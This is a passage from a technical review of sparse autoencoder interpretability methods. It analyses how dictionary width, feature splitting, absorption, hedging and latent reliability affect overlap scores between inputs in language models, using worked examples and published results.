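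The theory supports conclusions about ideal dictionaries more strongly than conclusions about trained ones. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. An SAE's encoder may be unable to produce the optimal activations, and TopK and JumpReLU SAEs enforce sparsity differently. Dorrell's empirical tests covered pairs of latents and samples of up to 100. The first-letter results provide evidence about trained SAEs, showing absorption in several designs.

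A shared latent can also be the cheaper choice. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, whose members (apple, banana, pear) share a parent direction and each add a component of length α of their own. If k members are present at once and the penalty is λ for each active latent, separate latents cost λk and reconstruct the activation exactly. One parent latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

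λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two fruits present, λ has to exceed 2α² for the parent latent to give a lower loss than the specific latents. With only one fruit, no finite λ is large enough, because the loss is λ with the specific latent and λ + α² with the parent. The first-letter task resembles the one-fruit case because each token is only one word, so a stronger penalty would not favour a general S latent.

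In simulations that compared the two losses, the observed threshold was within 6% of the prediction in all 30 settings. Trained TopK SAEs matched the prediction in only 12 of 16 settings, because some kept a parent latent alongside more specific ones. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the collapse into a shared parent, which is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it.

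### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A small dictionary may have a latent for dogs but none for Labradors. Dorrell's theory implies that the optimal dog latent then includes some of the Labrador direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal in the model. This kind of merging is the hedging mentioned earlier. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces it to minimizing reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

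One of their examples can be worked out by hand. An SAE has a single latent and uses the same direction to encode and decode. The dog feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with the Labrador feature on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the dog direction, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10. If it instead points along the dog direction plus 0.3 times the Labrador direction, the error rises to about 0.08 on the first group but falls to 0.45 on the second. The average drops to 0.07, even though the latent no longer reconstructs the dog feature perfectly when it occurs alone. A sparsity penalty did not move the best direction in this example, since the latent fires on the same tokens either way.

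Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, a single latent again mixed them, although a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent this. When they tended to occur apart, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. In both cases, the SAE learned the features correctly when it had a latent for each.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption mainly changes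 the encoder of the general latent.

In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a newly added latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets, the files that control how a web page looks. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Across dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell as dictionary size grew. It was far greater at 4,096 latents and below, but did not reach zero even in the largest dictionary. L0 had much less effect than dictionary size.

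Whether a merged latent is a mistake depends on what the SAE should recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a model may merge correlated features. In that case, a latent that also merges them would describe the model correctly. Reconstruction error can't distinguish this case from hedging, because a mixed direction lowers the error in both.

Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one distortion but increases another. In a dictionary that is too small, latents include parts of features that have no latent of their own, which is called hedging. In a larger dictionary, those features get their own latents, but the general latents may stop firing on inputs that the specific ones cover, which is called absorption. Together, the first-letter and hedging experiments found both problems in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets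 of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption, but hedging still occurs in their small inner subsets, as it does in other narrow dictionaries.

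## How can two inputs share a feature at one width and none at another?

The coloured shapes example from Leask and colleagues shows how a larger dictionary can remove the overlap between two inputs. The smaller SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A blue square activates "blue" and "square", and a blue circle activates "blue" and "circle". One latent fires on both inputs and three fire on at least one, so the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. The larger SAE has nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The blue square activates only "blue square" and the blue circle only "blue circle", so the overlap is 0.

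Both SAEs can reconstruct both activation vectors exactly. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally strong, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 whichever SAE encodes them. The larger SAE's decoder directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" also have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they still contain the shared colour, but the Jaccard score doesn't depend on decoder directions.

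The larger SAE also hides differences between pairs. The nine coloured shapes form 36 pairs, of which 18 share a colour or a shape and 18 share neither. With six latents, the first 18 pairs score 1/3 and the rest score 0. With nine latents, all 36 pairs score 0, so a blue square and a blue circle get the same score as a blue square and a red triangle.

### The score after a split

Real inputs activate dozens of latents, and only some of these split when the dictionary grows. Suppose that k latents fire on each of two inputs and that s of them fire on both, so that J = s/(2k − s). In a larger dictionary, a fraction q of the shared latents have split into narrower latents, or children. Let c be the probability that the two inputs activate the same child of a split latent. Then s(1 − q) shared latents remain as they were, and on average sqc of the split ones still give the inputs a child in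 common. The new number of shared latents is

s′ = s(1 − q) + sqc = s(1 − q + qc)

This example uses k = 40, which is close to the L0 of most of the GPT-2 dictionaries, and invented values for everything else. With s = 20, J is 20/60, or 0.33, before any split. If half of the shared latents split and c is 0.25, the inputs share 12.5 latents on average and J falls to 12.5/67.5, or about 0.19. If all of them split, the inputs share 5 and J falls to about 0.07.

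J falls by a larger percentage than the number of shared latents. When a shared latent splits and the inputs activate different children, the number of latents active on both inputs falls by one, and the number active on at least one rises by one. In the first case, the inputs lose 37.5% of their shared latents, but J falls by 44%.

The formula assumes clean splits, without the small gaps and overlaps that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* allows for, so exactly one child fires wherever the parent fired and k stays the same. It also assumes that the parent disappears, that latents which fired on only one input do not produce shared ones, and that c is the same for every split latent. The nearly constant L0 of the GPT-2 dictionaries is consistent with the assumption about k but doesn't test the others.

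The value of c depends on the two inputs as well as on the dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with no general latent left. After the split, c is 1 for two commas and 0 for a comma and a question mark. For two punctuation marks picked at random, c is on average the sum of the squares of the share of punctuation marks each latent covers. This is 1/3 if the three marks are equally common, and about 0.67 if they make up 80%, 15% and 5% of punctuation marks. Four equally common marks, each with its own latent, would give 0.25.

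Similar inputs should have a higher c than random ones, because they share more of the properties that separate the children. Two base64 tokens made of letters will probably activate the same base64 latent in the larger dictionary, while a letter token and a digit token probably will not. The larger dictionary can therefore separate pairs that scored the same with the smaller one. Suppose two pairs each share 20 of 40 latents and half of the shared latents split, with a c of 0.9 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Both pairs score 0.33 with the smaller dictionary, but 0.31 and 0.16 with the larger one.

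This extra detail is useful only if the model responds differently to inputs that activate different child latents. It may not in cases like the two-valued GPT-2 feature that Makelov and colleagues found spread over at least ten latents. If ten such latents were equally common and never fired together, two random prompts with the same value of the feature would share a latent only 10% of the time.

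### Latents that do not split cleanly

Sometimes the broad latent remains alongside its children. Two inputs that shared it still do, but each may also activate a child. In the illustration with 40 active latents, suppose ten of the 20 shared latents gain children and the parents keep firing. Each input activates ten more latents, and on average 2.5 of these are the same. If the active sets can grow to 50 latents, J is 22.5/77.5, or 0.29, so most of the original overlap remains.

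The sets can't grow in a TopK SAE because their size is fixed, so ten other latents must drop out of each. J falls to 0.19 if the inputs shared all ten, the same value as if the parents had disappeared, and rises to 0.39 if they shared none of the ten.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* provides evidence that broad latents survive in large dictionaries. It tests how well SAEs recover known hierarchies, including one of word prefixes in which "a" is the parent and two-letter prefixes are its children. Larger dictionaries increasingly recovered parents and children together, and recovery was generally best at about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. Recovery of the "a" prefix itself fell and then rose as the dictionary grew, so this feature's contribution to the overlap between two words that start with "a" could also fall and then rise.

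The dip disappeared when the researchers matched the sparsity of the smaller dictionaries to that of the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from overly tight sparsity limits. If so, some of the overlap lost at middle sizes is due to the number of latents allowed to fire, and an SAE of the same width with a different L0 might not lose it.

Feature absorption also leaves the broad latent in place, but the latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. Suppose "snake", "seven" and "short" all activate the "starts with S" latent in a small dictionary, and a larger dictionary has absorbed the S direction into its "short" latent, as in the example from Chanin and colleagues. "Snake" and "seven" still share the S latent, but "snake" and "short" do not. For the second pair, absorption has the same effect on the overlap score as a split in which the two inputs activate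 different child latents.

Absorption therefore lowers the overlap unevenly. If specific latents have absorbed a fraction a of the S words, two random S words both activate the general latent with probability (1 − a)². With a = 0.35, about the highest average in the first-letter experiments, a random pair would share the general latent about 42% of the time. Some other pairs would share a specific latent instead, as two variants of "short" do. An evaluator cannot tell which kind of pair they have from the active latents alone. If a "starts with S" latent fires on only one of two inputs, the words appear to start with different letters, even when both start with S.

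Composition, in which one latent replaces a combination of several, can raise or lower J. Suppose a small dictionary represents a large blue square and a small blue square with three latents each, and the inputs share two of them, "blue" and "square". J is 2/4, or 0.5. If a larger dictionary replaces "blue" and "square" with "blue square", the inputs share one of three distinct latents, and J falls to 0.33 even though they still have the same properties in common.

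If the inputs did not share the latents that were combined, the score rises instead. A large red circle and a large blue square share only "large" out of five latents, so J is 0.2. If latents for "red circle" and "blue square" replace the separate colour and shape latents, the inputs share one latent out of three, and J rises to 0.33 because each input now has one unshared latent instead of two.

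A larger dictionary can also create overlap where there was none, when one of its latents matches parts of several latents in a smaller dictionary. Suppose the smaller dictionary has one latent for algebra and another for physics, while the larger one has a latent for definitions in technical writing. A definition from an algebra text and one from a physics text activate different latents in the smaller dictionary but share one in the larger. The merging that Bricken and colleagues observed could have this effect, although they did not measure how often it makes two inputs more alike.

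Novel latents, which represent information that the smaller SAE missed, raise the score when the new information is common to both inputs and lower it when it is not. If m novel latents fire on each input and r of them fire on both, the score becomes

J = (s + r) / (2(k + m) − s − r)

Adding novel latents raises J whenever the inputs share a larger fraction of them than of the old latents (r/m > s/k). Suppose again that each input has 40 active latents, 20 of them shared, and that each gains five novel latents. J rises from 0.33 to 0.38 if all five are shared and falls to 0.29 if none are. As an example of a shared novel latent, two news reports about different earthquakes could share an earthquake latent in the 4M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but not in the 1M dictionary, which has no such latent.

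### When the score has to fall

A larger dictionary cannot raise the overlap if it strictly refines the smaller one, meaning that every latent in the smaller dictionary either stays the same or splits cleanly, and every latent in the larger dictionary comes from exactly one latent in the smaller. Each active latent then has exactly one active successor, so both active sets keep their size. If two inputs share a successor, they also shared the latent it came from. Only one child of each latent can fire on a given input, so different shared successors come from different shared latents. The inputs therefore can't share more latents than before, and J can only fall or stay the same.

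Each condition can fail in real dictionaries, so an evaluator can't rely on a high score from a large dictionary to guarantee that every smaller one would score at least as high. For instance, the overlap can rise if two children of one parent fire together. If two inputs each activate two latents and have one in common, J is 1/3. If the shared latent then splits into two children that both fire on both inputs, the inputs share two latents out of four and J rises to 1/2.

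Bricken and colleagues' merging latents and the latents that Leask and colleagues interpret as compositions break the rule that every latent comes from a single parent. Random variation in training is another reason to doubt strict refinement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs with 16,384 latents trained from different random seeds. A latent counts as matched if its decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with one in the other SAE. After training on about 200 million activations, only about 20% of the latents had a match. The figure was 30% for two SAEs that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order.

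The strict cut-off probably explains part of the gap from the 94% that Leask and colleagues found with a cut-off of 0.7. The amount of training may also contribute, because the match rate between seeds rose as training went on. A larger SAE usually starts from new random weights, and its training loss doesn't depend on the smaller SAE. So when overlap differs between two widths, part of the difference may come from the change of seed rather than the change of width.

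### How many latents unrelated inputs share

The dictionary size also affects how many latents two unrelated inputs share by chance. Suppose that k latents fire on each input, picked at random from n with equal probability. Each latent that fires on the first input then has a probability of k/n of also firing on the second, so the expected number of shared latents is

k × k/n = k²/n

If two unrelated inputs each activate 40 latents at random, they share an average of 2.1 latents in a dictionary of 768 and 0.016 in a dictionary of 98,304. The corresponding Jaccard overlap scores are about 0.027 and 0.0002. Two inputs that share one latent in the small dictionary therefore overlap less than the average unrelated pair. In the large dictionary, fewer than 2% of unrelated pairs would share any latent.

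Real latents fire at very different rates. If latent i fires on a fraction p_i of inputs, two independent inputs share Σ p_i² latents on average. For a given average number of active latents, this sum is smallest when all the rates are equal, as in the case above. So k²/n is the minimum overlap expected by chance, and the real value is higher.

The dictionaries in Karne's English and Russian study had 16,384 latents. If all latents fired equally often, two texts with about 22 active latents each would share about 0.03 latents on average by chance. Unrelated sentences in the study had an average overlap of 0.13, which corresponds to about five shared latents, more than 150 times as many. The comparison is rough because 0.13 is an average over all layers, but a few common latents almost certainly account for most of the chance overlap.

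Common latents also make the chance level less sensitive to width. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five latents fire on every input and the other 35 are drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary. Unrelated inputs then share 6.6 latents with a dictionary of 768 and 5.0 with a dictionary of 98,304, so the overlap falls from 0.09 to 0.07 instead of almost to zero. It falls further only if the larger dictionary also splits the five common latents, as Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries did with latents for "the".

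The chance level therefore has to be measured for each SAE and each kind of input. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared 30 sentences in Serbian and English, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents for five Gemma models. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets had an average overlap of 0.28, and unrelated Serbian and English sentences had 0.19. Both are higher than the 0.13 from the dictionary of 16,384 latents, which is a quarter of the size. The SAEs in the two studies differed in sparsity, and the 0.28 and 0.19 are averages over several models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. It does show that a larger dictionary does not necessarily have a lower chance level.

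*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with a similar problem when comparing latents from two SAEs. It calls a latent novel if the inputs it fires on have a Jaccard overlap below 0.1 with the inputs of every latent in a reference SAE. Rare latents can fall below this cut-off just because they fire on few inputs. To test for this, the researchers drew 20 random sets of inputs for each latent, matched in size, and measured their overlap in the same way. The random sets routinely fell below 0.1, so rarity had inflated the count of novel latents. The real latents still overlapped more than the random sets did. For pairs of inputs, the equivalent check is to draw random sets of active latents in which each latent keeps its own firing rate.

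### Three ways to turn a score into a verdict

An evaluator can compare an overlap score with a fixed cut-off, the scores of unrelated inputs, or the scores of other pairs. The table uses invented numbers to show how a change of width could affect each method. In this example, each input activates 40 latents and half of the shared latents split. The last two columns follow from the formula for clean splits.

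| Pair of inputs | Shared latents, small dictionary | c | Overlap, small dictionary | Overlap, large dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same format, different content | 26 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrases | 24 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Same topic | 20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated | 8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A fixed cut-off is the most fragile of the three. At a cut-off of 0.3, every pair except the unrelated one counts as "same processing" with the small dictionary, but only the paraphrases do with the large one. With 40 active latents, a score of 0.3 requires 19 shared latents, so the same-topic pair, which shares 20, falls below the cut-off if it loses two. A pair far above the cut-off can lose many more and still count as "same processing".

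The Gemma results in *One Language, Two Scripts* show the same weakness when model size changes instead of dictionary width. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two alphabets had an overlap of 0.50, and unrelated sentences had about 0.42. In the largest model, the overlaps were 0.65 and about 0.21. A cut-off of 0.4 would separate the two kinds of pair in the largest model, but in the smallest, the average unrelated pair would be classified as "same processing".

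Comparing a score with that of unrelated inputs corrects for changes in the chance level. Karne's conclusions rest mainly on such comparisons. He infers that SAE latents represent meaning across alphabets because the same sentence in two alphabets scored 0.58, well above the 0.28 for unrelated sentences. But the result can depend on whether the comparison uses a difference or a ratio. In the table, the same-topic pair scores 0.22 above the unrelated pair with the small dictionary and only 0.13 above it with the large one, while the ratio of their scores rises from 3.0 to 3.2. The same-topic pair would therefore meet a required margin of 0.2 only with the small dictionary, but would meet a required ratio of 2.5 with both.

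The evaluator could instead count how many unrelated pairs score as high as the pair in question. This avoids choosing between a margin and a ratio, but the test can become too easy to pass in a large dictionary. If all 98,304 latents fired equally often and 40 were active on each input, a pair sharing just one latent would score above 98% of unrelated pairs. That would be good evidence that the inputs have something in common, but very weak evidence that the model processes them the same way.

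If q and c are the same for every pair, every pair keeps the same fraction of its shared latents, so the ranking can't change. Karne found that the scores fell but kept their order when he repeated his English and Russian experiment with a dictionary 16 times as large. The ranking can change when some pairs lose a larger fraction of their shared latents than others. In the table, the pair with the same format has two more shared latents than the paraphrases with the small dictionary, but ranks below them with the large one because it keeps only 55% of its shared latents while the paraphrases keep 90%.

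The larger the gap between two overlap scores, the more unevenly features can split before the ranking reverses. *One Language, Two Scripts* reports scores of 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets, about 0.54 for paraphrases in the same alphabet, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different alphabets. If all the active sets were the same size, the inputs would share about 73%, 70% and 44% of their latents. The same-sentence pair would fall below the paraphrases if splitting removed about 5% more of its shared latents than of theirs, but it would have to lose about 40% more than the unrelated sentences to fall below them. The conclusion that meaning matters is therefore much more robust to a change of width than the conclusion that changing the alphabet matters less than changing the wording.

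A ranking can also collapse into ties, as it does for the 36 pairs of coloured shapes. Even a stable ranking gives only an order, so the model could still process the two inputs in the highest-ranked pair differently. To judge whether it does, an evaluator needs a reference pair that the model is known to process in the same way. The evidence for that must come from something other than the overlap score.

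## How much does measured overlap change when the width changes?

Few studies have encoded the same inputs with SAEs of two sizes and compared the overlap scores. Karne's study of English, Russian and Serbian is the most direct test. Its scores were lower with the larger dictionary but ranked in the same order. Two other studies measure things that affect overlap. One counts the latents that respond to a word regardless of its meaning, and the other tests how reliably a latent fires on texts like those that normally activate it.

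### The same sentence in three languages

Karne wanted to know how much overlap remains when only the script, wording or language of a sentence changes. He used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, textbooks and travel guides. Serbian let him change the script alone, because a program can convert its Cyrillic spelling to Latin letter by letter. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

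The table gives the average overlap across all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, using the latents active on the last token. The final column converts each score into a number of shared latents, assuming 22 are active on each text.

| Pair | What differs | Average overlap | Shared latents out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | Script | 0.73 | 19 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | About 0.65 | 17 |
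| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 or 13 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Cyrillic text breaks into more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, which could have lowered the overlap between scripts. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

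The scores also change with depth. Overlap between the two scripts stays high until it drops sharply near the output, while overlap between Serbian and Russian declines through the second half of the network. Overlap between English paraphrases stays roughly flat.

### Sixteen times as many latents

All of those scores come from dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Karne repeated the comparisons with dictionaries of about 262,000. He reports a "uniform downward shift" in the scores, but says the curves across layers and the order of the comparisons were nearly identical. He plots the new scores but doesn't give averages, so the text doesn't show how far the scores fell, or whether the gap of 0.26 between translated paraphrases and unrelated sentences grew or shrank.

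Even a small drop in overlap can change an evaluator's verdict if they use a fixed cut-off. With the smaller dictionary, the same sentence in Serbian and Russian has an average overlap of 0.50. If the cut-off is 0.5, any drop would change the verdict for a pair with average overlap from "same processing" to "different processing".

Some of the gaps are very large, which makes the preserved order less impressive. A score of 0.39 means that two texts share about 56% of their latents, and 0.13 means that they share about 23%. For the two scores to meet, the translated paraphrases would have to lose 59% of their shared latents while the unrelated sentences lost none. The order of script and wording is a harder test, because it would reverse if the Serbian pairs lost roughly 7% more of their shared latents than the English paraphrases did.

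The order is also based on averages over 300 pairs. A pair that shares 15 of 22 latents scores 0.52, and sharing one fewer lowers the score to 0.47. Many pairs could cross a cut-off of 0.5 or swap ranks without changing the order of the averages. Karne does not report how often either happened.

If the shift was literally uniform, similar pairs kept a larger share of their common latents. For example, if every average fell by 0.05, the two Serbian scripts would have lost about 4% of their shared latents, the English and Russian paraphrases 10%, and the unrelated sentences 36%. This would fit the expectation that similar inputs usually activate the same child when a latent splits. But "uniform" describes how a graph looks, so it can't support a precise estimate.

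Karne attributes the shift to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the SAEs that cover every layer, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) aimed for the same L0 at both widths, either 10 or 100. If training met those targets, the number of active latents stayed about the same and only the fraction of the dictionary that fires became smaller. A smaller fraction lowers the overlap expected by chance, but if all latents fire equally often, that overlap was already below 0.001 in the smaller dictionary, so lowering it further can't explain a visible drop in scores of 0.4 or 0.7.

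Splitting, latents that fire less reliably, and differences between training runs are more likely causes. Fewer active latents could still have contributed, since the number that fire can differ from the SAE's target. At layer 31, for example, Karne chose an SAE for its low L0, and an average of 22.4 latents fired on the last token of his texts. He gives no such figure for the larger dictionary. Even if fewer latents fired there, that would lower the Jaccard score only if shared latents were lost at a higher rate than the others.

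Karne varied other settings at the original width. SAEs with a higher L0 produced larger and noisier active sets, but the order of the comparisons and their curves across layers stayed the same. The order also held when he averaged activations over all the tokens, although the sizes of the effects changed. Two smaller Gemma models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, showed the same broad pattern, but the curves were noisier in the 1-billion-parameter model.

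In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap scores had the same order as in Gemma-3-27B, but the scores themselves differed. The average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48 in Llama and 0.73 in Gemma. The Llama dictionaries had about 32,000 latents, twice as many as the Gemma ones, but the model, tokenizer and SAE training also differed, so the drop of 0.25 can't be attributed to width.

### Why unrelated sentences share five latents

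Unrelated sentences share many more latents than they would if every latent fired equally often. In Gemma Scope 2, latents that fire on almost any text are probably not the reason. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on latents that fire very often, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that it prevented such latents from forming.

Karne's choice of token suggests another explanation. A written sentence normally ends in a full stop, so most of his active sets probably describe a full stop at the end of a factual sentence. A latent for such full stops might fire on only a few percent of tokens in ordinary text, and so incur little of the penalty, but it could fire on nearly every input in this test. The chance level depends on how often latents fire on the inputs being compared, so a few such latents could supply most of the five. The sentences also have a similar formal style,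 and Karne matched the unrelated ones for length.

Latents that seem to be about content also contribute to overlap. In a separate part of the study, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described a topic or meaning. On unrelated sentences, these latents still fired between 4% and 23% of the time, depending on the layer and language.

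These explanations predict different effects of width. The baseline would stay near 0.13 if a general full-stop latent stays intact in a larger dictionary, and would fall if that latent splits by the kind of sentence it ends. Latents for "the" split by context in a similar way in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Listing the latents that unrelated pairs share at each width would show which happens.

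### SAEs designed to resist splitting

Karne's result may not apply to ordinary SAEs, because McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a Matryoshka method, which uses nested subsets of latents and is intended to keep general latents in large dictionaries. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes this as "a version of Matryoshka loss" used to reduce feature absorption, and Google DeepMind (2025) also names the technique. The SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs. Their loss adds to the reconstruction error a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active latents (L0) and a target, which pushes L0 up or down towards the target.

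*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Matryoshka SAEs with other SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAEs had significantly less absorption and splitting and needed fewer latents to identify a word's first letter, but their reconstructions were slightly worse.

Splitting and absorption are two of the main ways a larger dictionary can lower an overlap score, so width should have an unusually small effect in the SAEs Karne tested. The same sixteenfold increase might lower scores more, and less evenly across pairs, in an ordinary TopK or ReLU SAE. This is a prediction based on the training method, as Karne did not run the comparison.

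His Llama test partly addresses this gap. Those SAEs used TopK training with 50 active latents, and the comparisons came out in the same order, so the order doesn't seem to depend on Matryoshka training. But he used only one width for Llama, so the test can't show whether ordinary SAEs keep that order as they get wider.

### Latents that fire on both senses of a word

Two inputs can share latents because they contain the same word, even if the word means something different in each. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, measured how much overlap comes from word form. For each of 407 nouns and verbs, they collected sentences using two distinct senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, from SemCor, in which people have tagged words with their dictionary senses.

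In nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the models' own neurons had more similar activations for two uses of the same word in different senses than for two synonyms used in the same sense. This difference in similarity shrank with depth. In GPT-2, the gap fell from 74% of the full range at the first layer to 29% at the last, where the full range is the difference in similarity between two uses of the same word in the same sense and two unrelated words.

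They then tested whether GPT-2 SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents separate the senses. A latent counted as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. It counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. The table gives averages per word.

| Layer | Share sense-blind, 32k | Share sense-blind, 128k | Sense-blind latents, 32k | Sense-blind latents, 128k | Active latents, 32k | Active latents, 128k |
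|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 33.6 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% | 7.4 | 7.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |

Dividing the sense-blind averages by the active averages does not exactly reproduce the shares. At layer 8, 2.7 divided by 18.6 is 14.5%, not 17.7%, probably because Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a share for each word and then averaged the shares. Both methods give a higher share in the larger dictionary at four of the five layers and a lower one at layer 11.

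If a larger dictionary replaced a general "bank" latent with one latent for each sense, the number of sense-blind latents should fall. It hardly changes at layers 0 to 8. The sense-blind share rises at layer 8 almost entirely because fewer other latents are active. The active total falls by 3.4 there, while the sense-blind count falls by only 0.1. The count drops clearly only at layer 11, from 3.9 to 2.9. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that a larger dictionary does not solve the problem. However, the table has no error ranges, so the differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

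The number of active latents falls by 5% to 18% at every layer, which may be a sign of splitting. If a latent that fires on 40% of the sentences about lenders splits into two that each fire on 20%, neither passes the 30% threshold. The count then falls, even though one of the two fires wherever the original did. Counting latents for each word can therefore hide some of the change that a Jaccard score for two particular sentences would show.

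The measure also differs from Jaccard overlap in that a latent that fires strongly for one sense and weakly for the other counts as shared in a Jaccard score but not as sense-blind. The results still show that one source of overlap remains after a fourfold increase in width, at least in GPT-2. Two prompts that use "bank" in different senses will probably keep sharing several latents.

Some of these latents are very general. One in the smaller dictionary, at layer 8, fired with similar strength on both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". It fired on 47.5% of all inputs, although its automatic label describes adjectives and adverbs that intensify sound or scale. A latent like this adds to the overlap of many pairs, but it is weak evidence that the two inputs in a pair are similar.

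Sense-blind units may also matter little to how a model tells the senses apart. When Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 with their averages, the model's accuracy at distinguishing senses fell by eight percentage points. Doing the same to sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. The result could differ for SAE latents, which they did not test this way.

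### How reliably a latent fires

Overlap also depends on whether a latent fires every time it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines this sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it.

For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, use them to write ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a written description of the latent, because an inaccurate description could produce unsuitable passages and make a good latent look unreliable.

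To check whether the generated passages were poor imitations, human judges compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the latents rather than the passages.

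Tian and colleagues applied the test to 29 JumpReLU SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. At a given width, latents were more sensitive in SAEs with a higher L0. Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the latents fire.

They also tested seven SAE designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and the small open model Pythia-160M. Sensitivity fell as width increased in all seven, including Matryoshka SAEs. So although Matryoshka training reduces splitting and absorption, it does not stop latents from becoming less reliable as the dictionary grows.

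These averages exclude latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens. They also exclude latents that failed to fire on more than 10% of their own examples once these were cut to about 20 tokens. This second filter removed 51% of the remaining latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest width of a million. Changing the cut-off did not alter the trend, but the latents that passed tend to be simpler and to depend less on distant context.

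Sensitivity can be translated roughly into overlap. Suppose two inputs are so alike that a latent active on one should always be active on the other, but actually fires on the other with probability p. If the active sets are the same size, the inputs share a fraction p of their latents, and

J = p / (2 − p)

A sensitivity of 0.93 gives an overlap of 0.87, and a sensitivity of 0.86 gives 0.75. A sixteenfold increase in width could therefore lower the overlap score by 0.12 for two inputs with no relevant difference between them. This calculation assumes that every active latent has the average sensitivity, including the kinds that Tian and colleagues left out.

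This loss adds to the loss from clean splitting. When a latent for all punctuation splits, a comma and a question mark stop sharing a latent. Two commas may also stop sharing one, because the new comma latent sometimes fails to fire. The sensitivity test detects only these failures to fire, since it uses only new passages with commas in them, so a comma latent can have a sensitivity of 1 even if it came from a latent for all punctuation.

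Some latents are also much less reliable than average. In one SAE with a million latents, Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 whose activating examples had a clear common theme, according to an automated test. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. If such a latent fires on only one of two inputs, that is very weak evidence of how they differ.

### Stable rankings with less reliable latents

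Tian and colleagues found that latents become less reliable in wider dictionaries, while Karne found nearly the same pattern of overlap across widths. These results are compatible because lower reliability can reduce the overlap scores of all input pairs by a similar proportion, which leaves their order unchanged.

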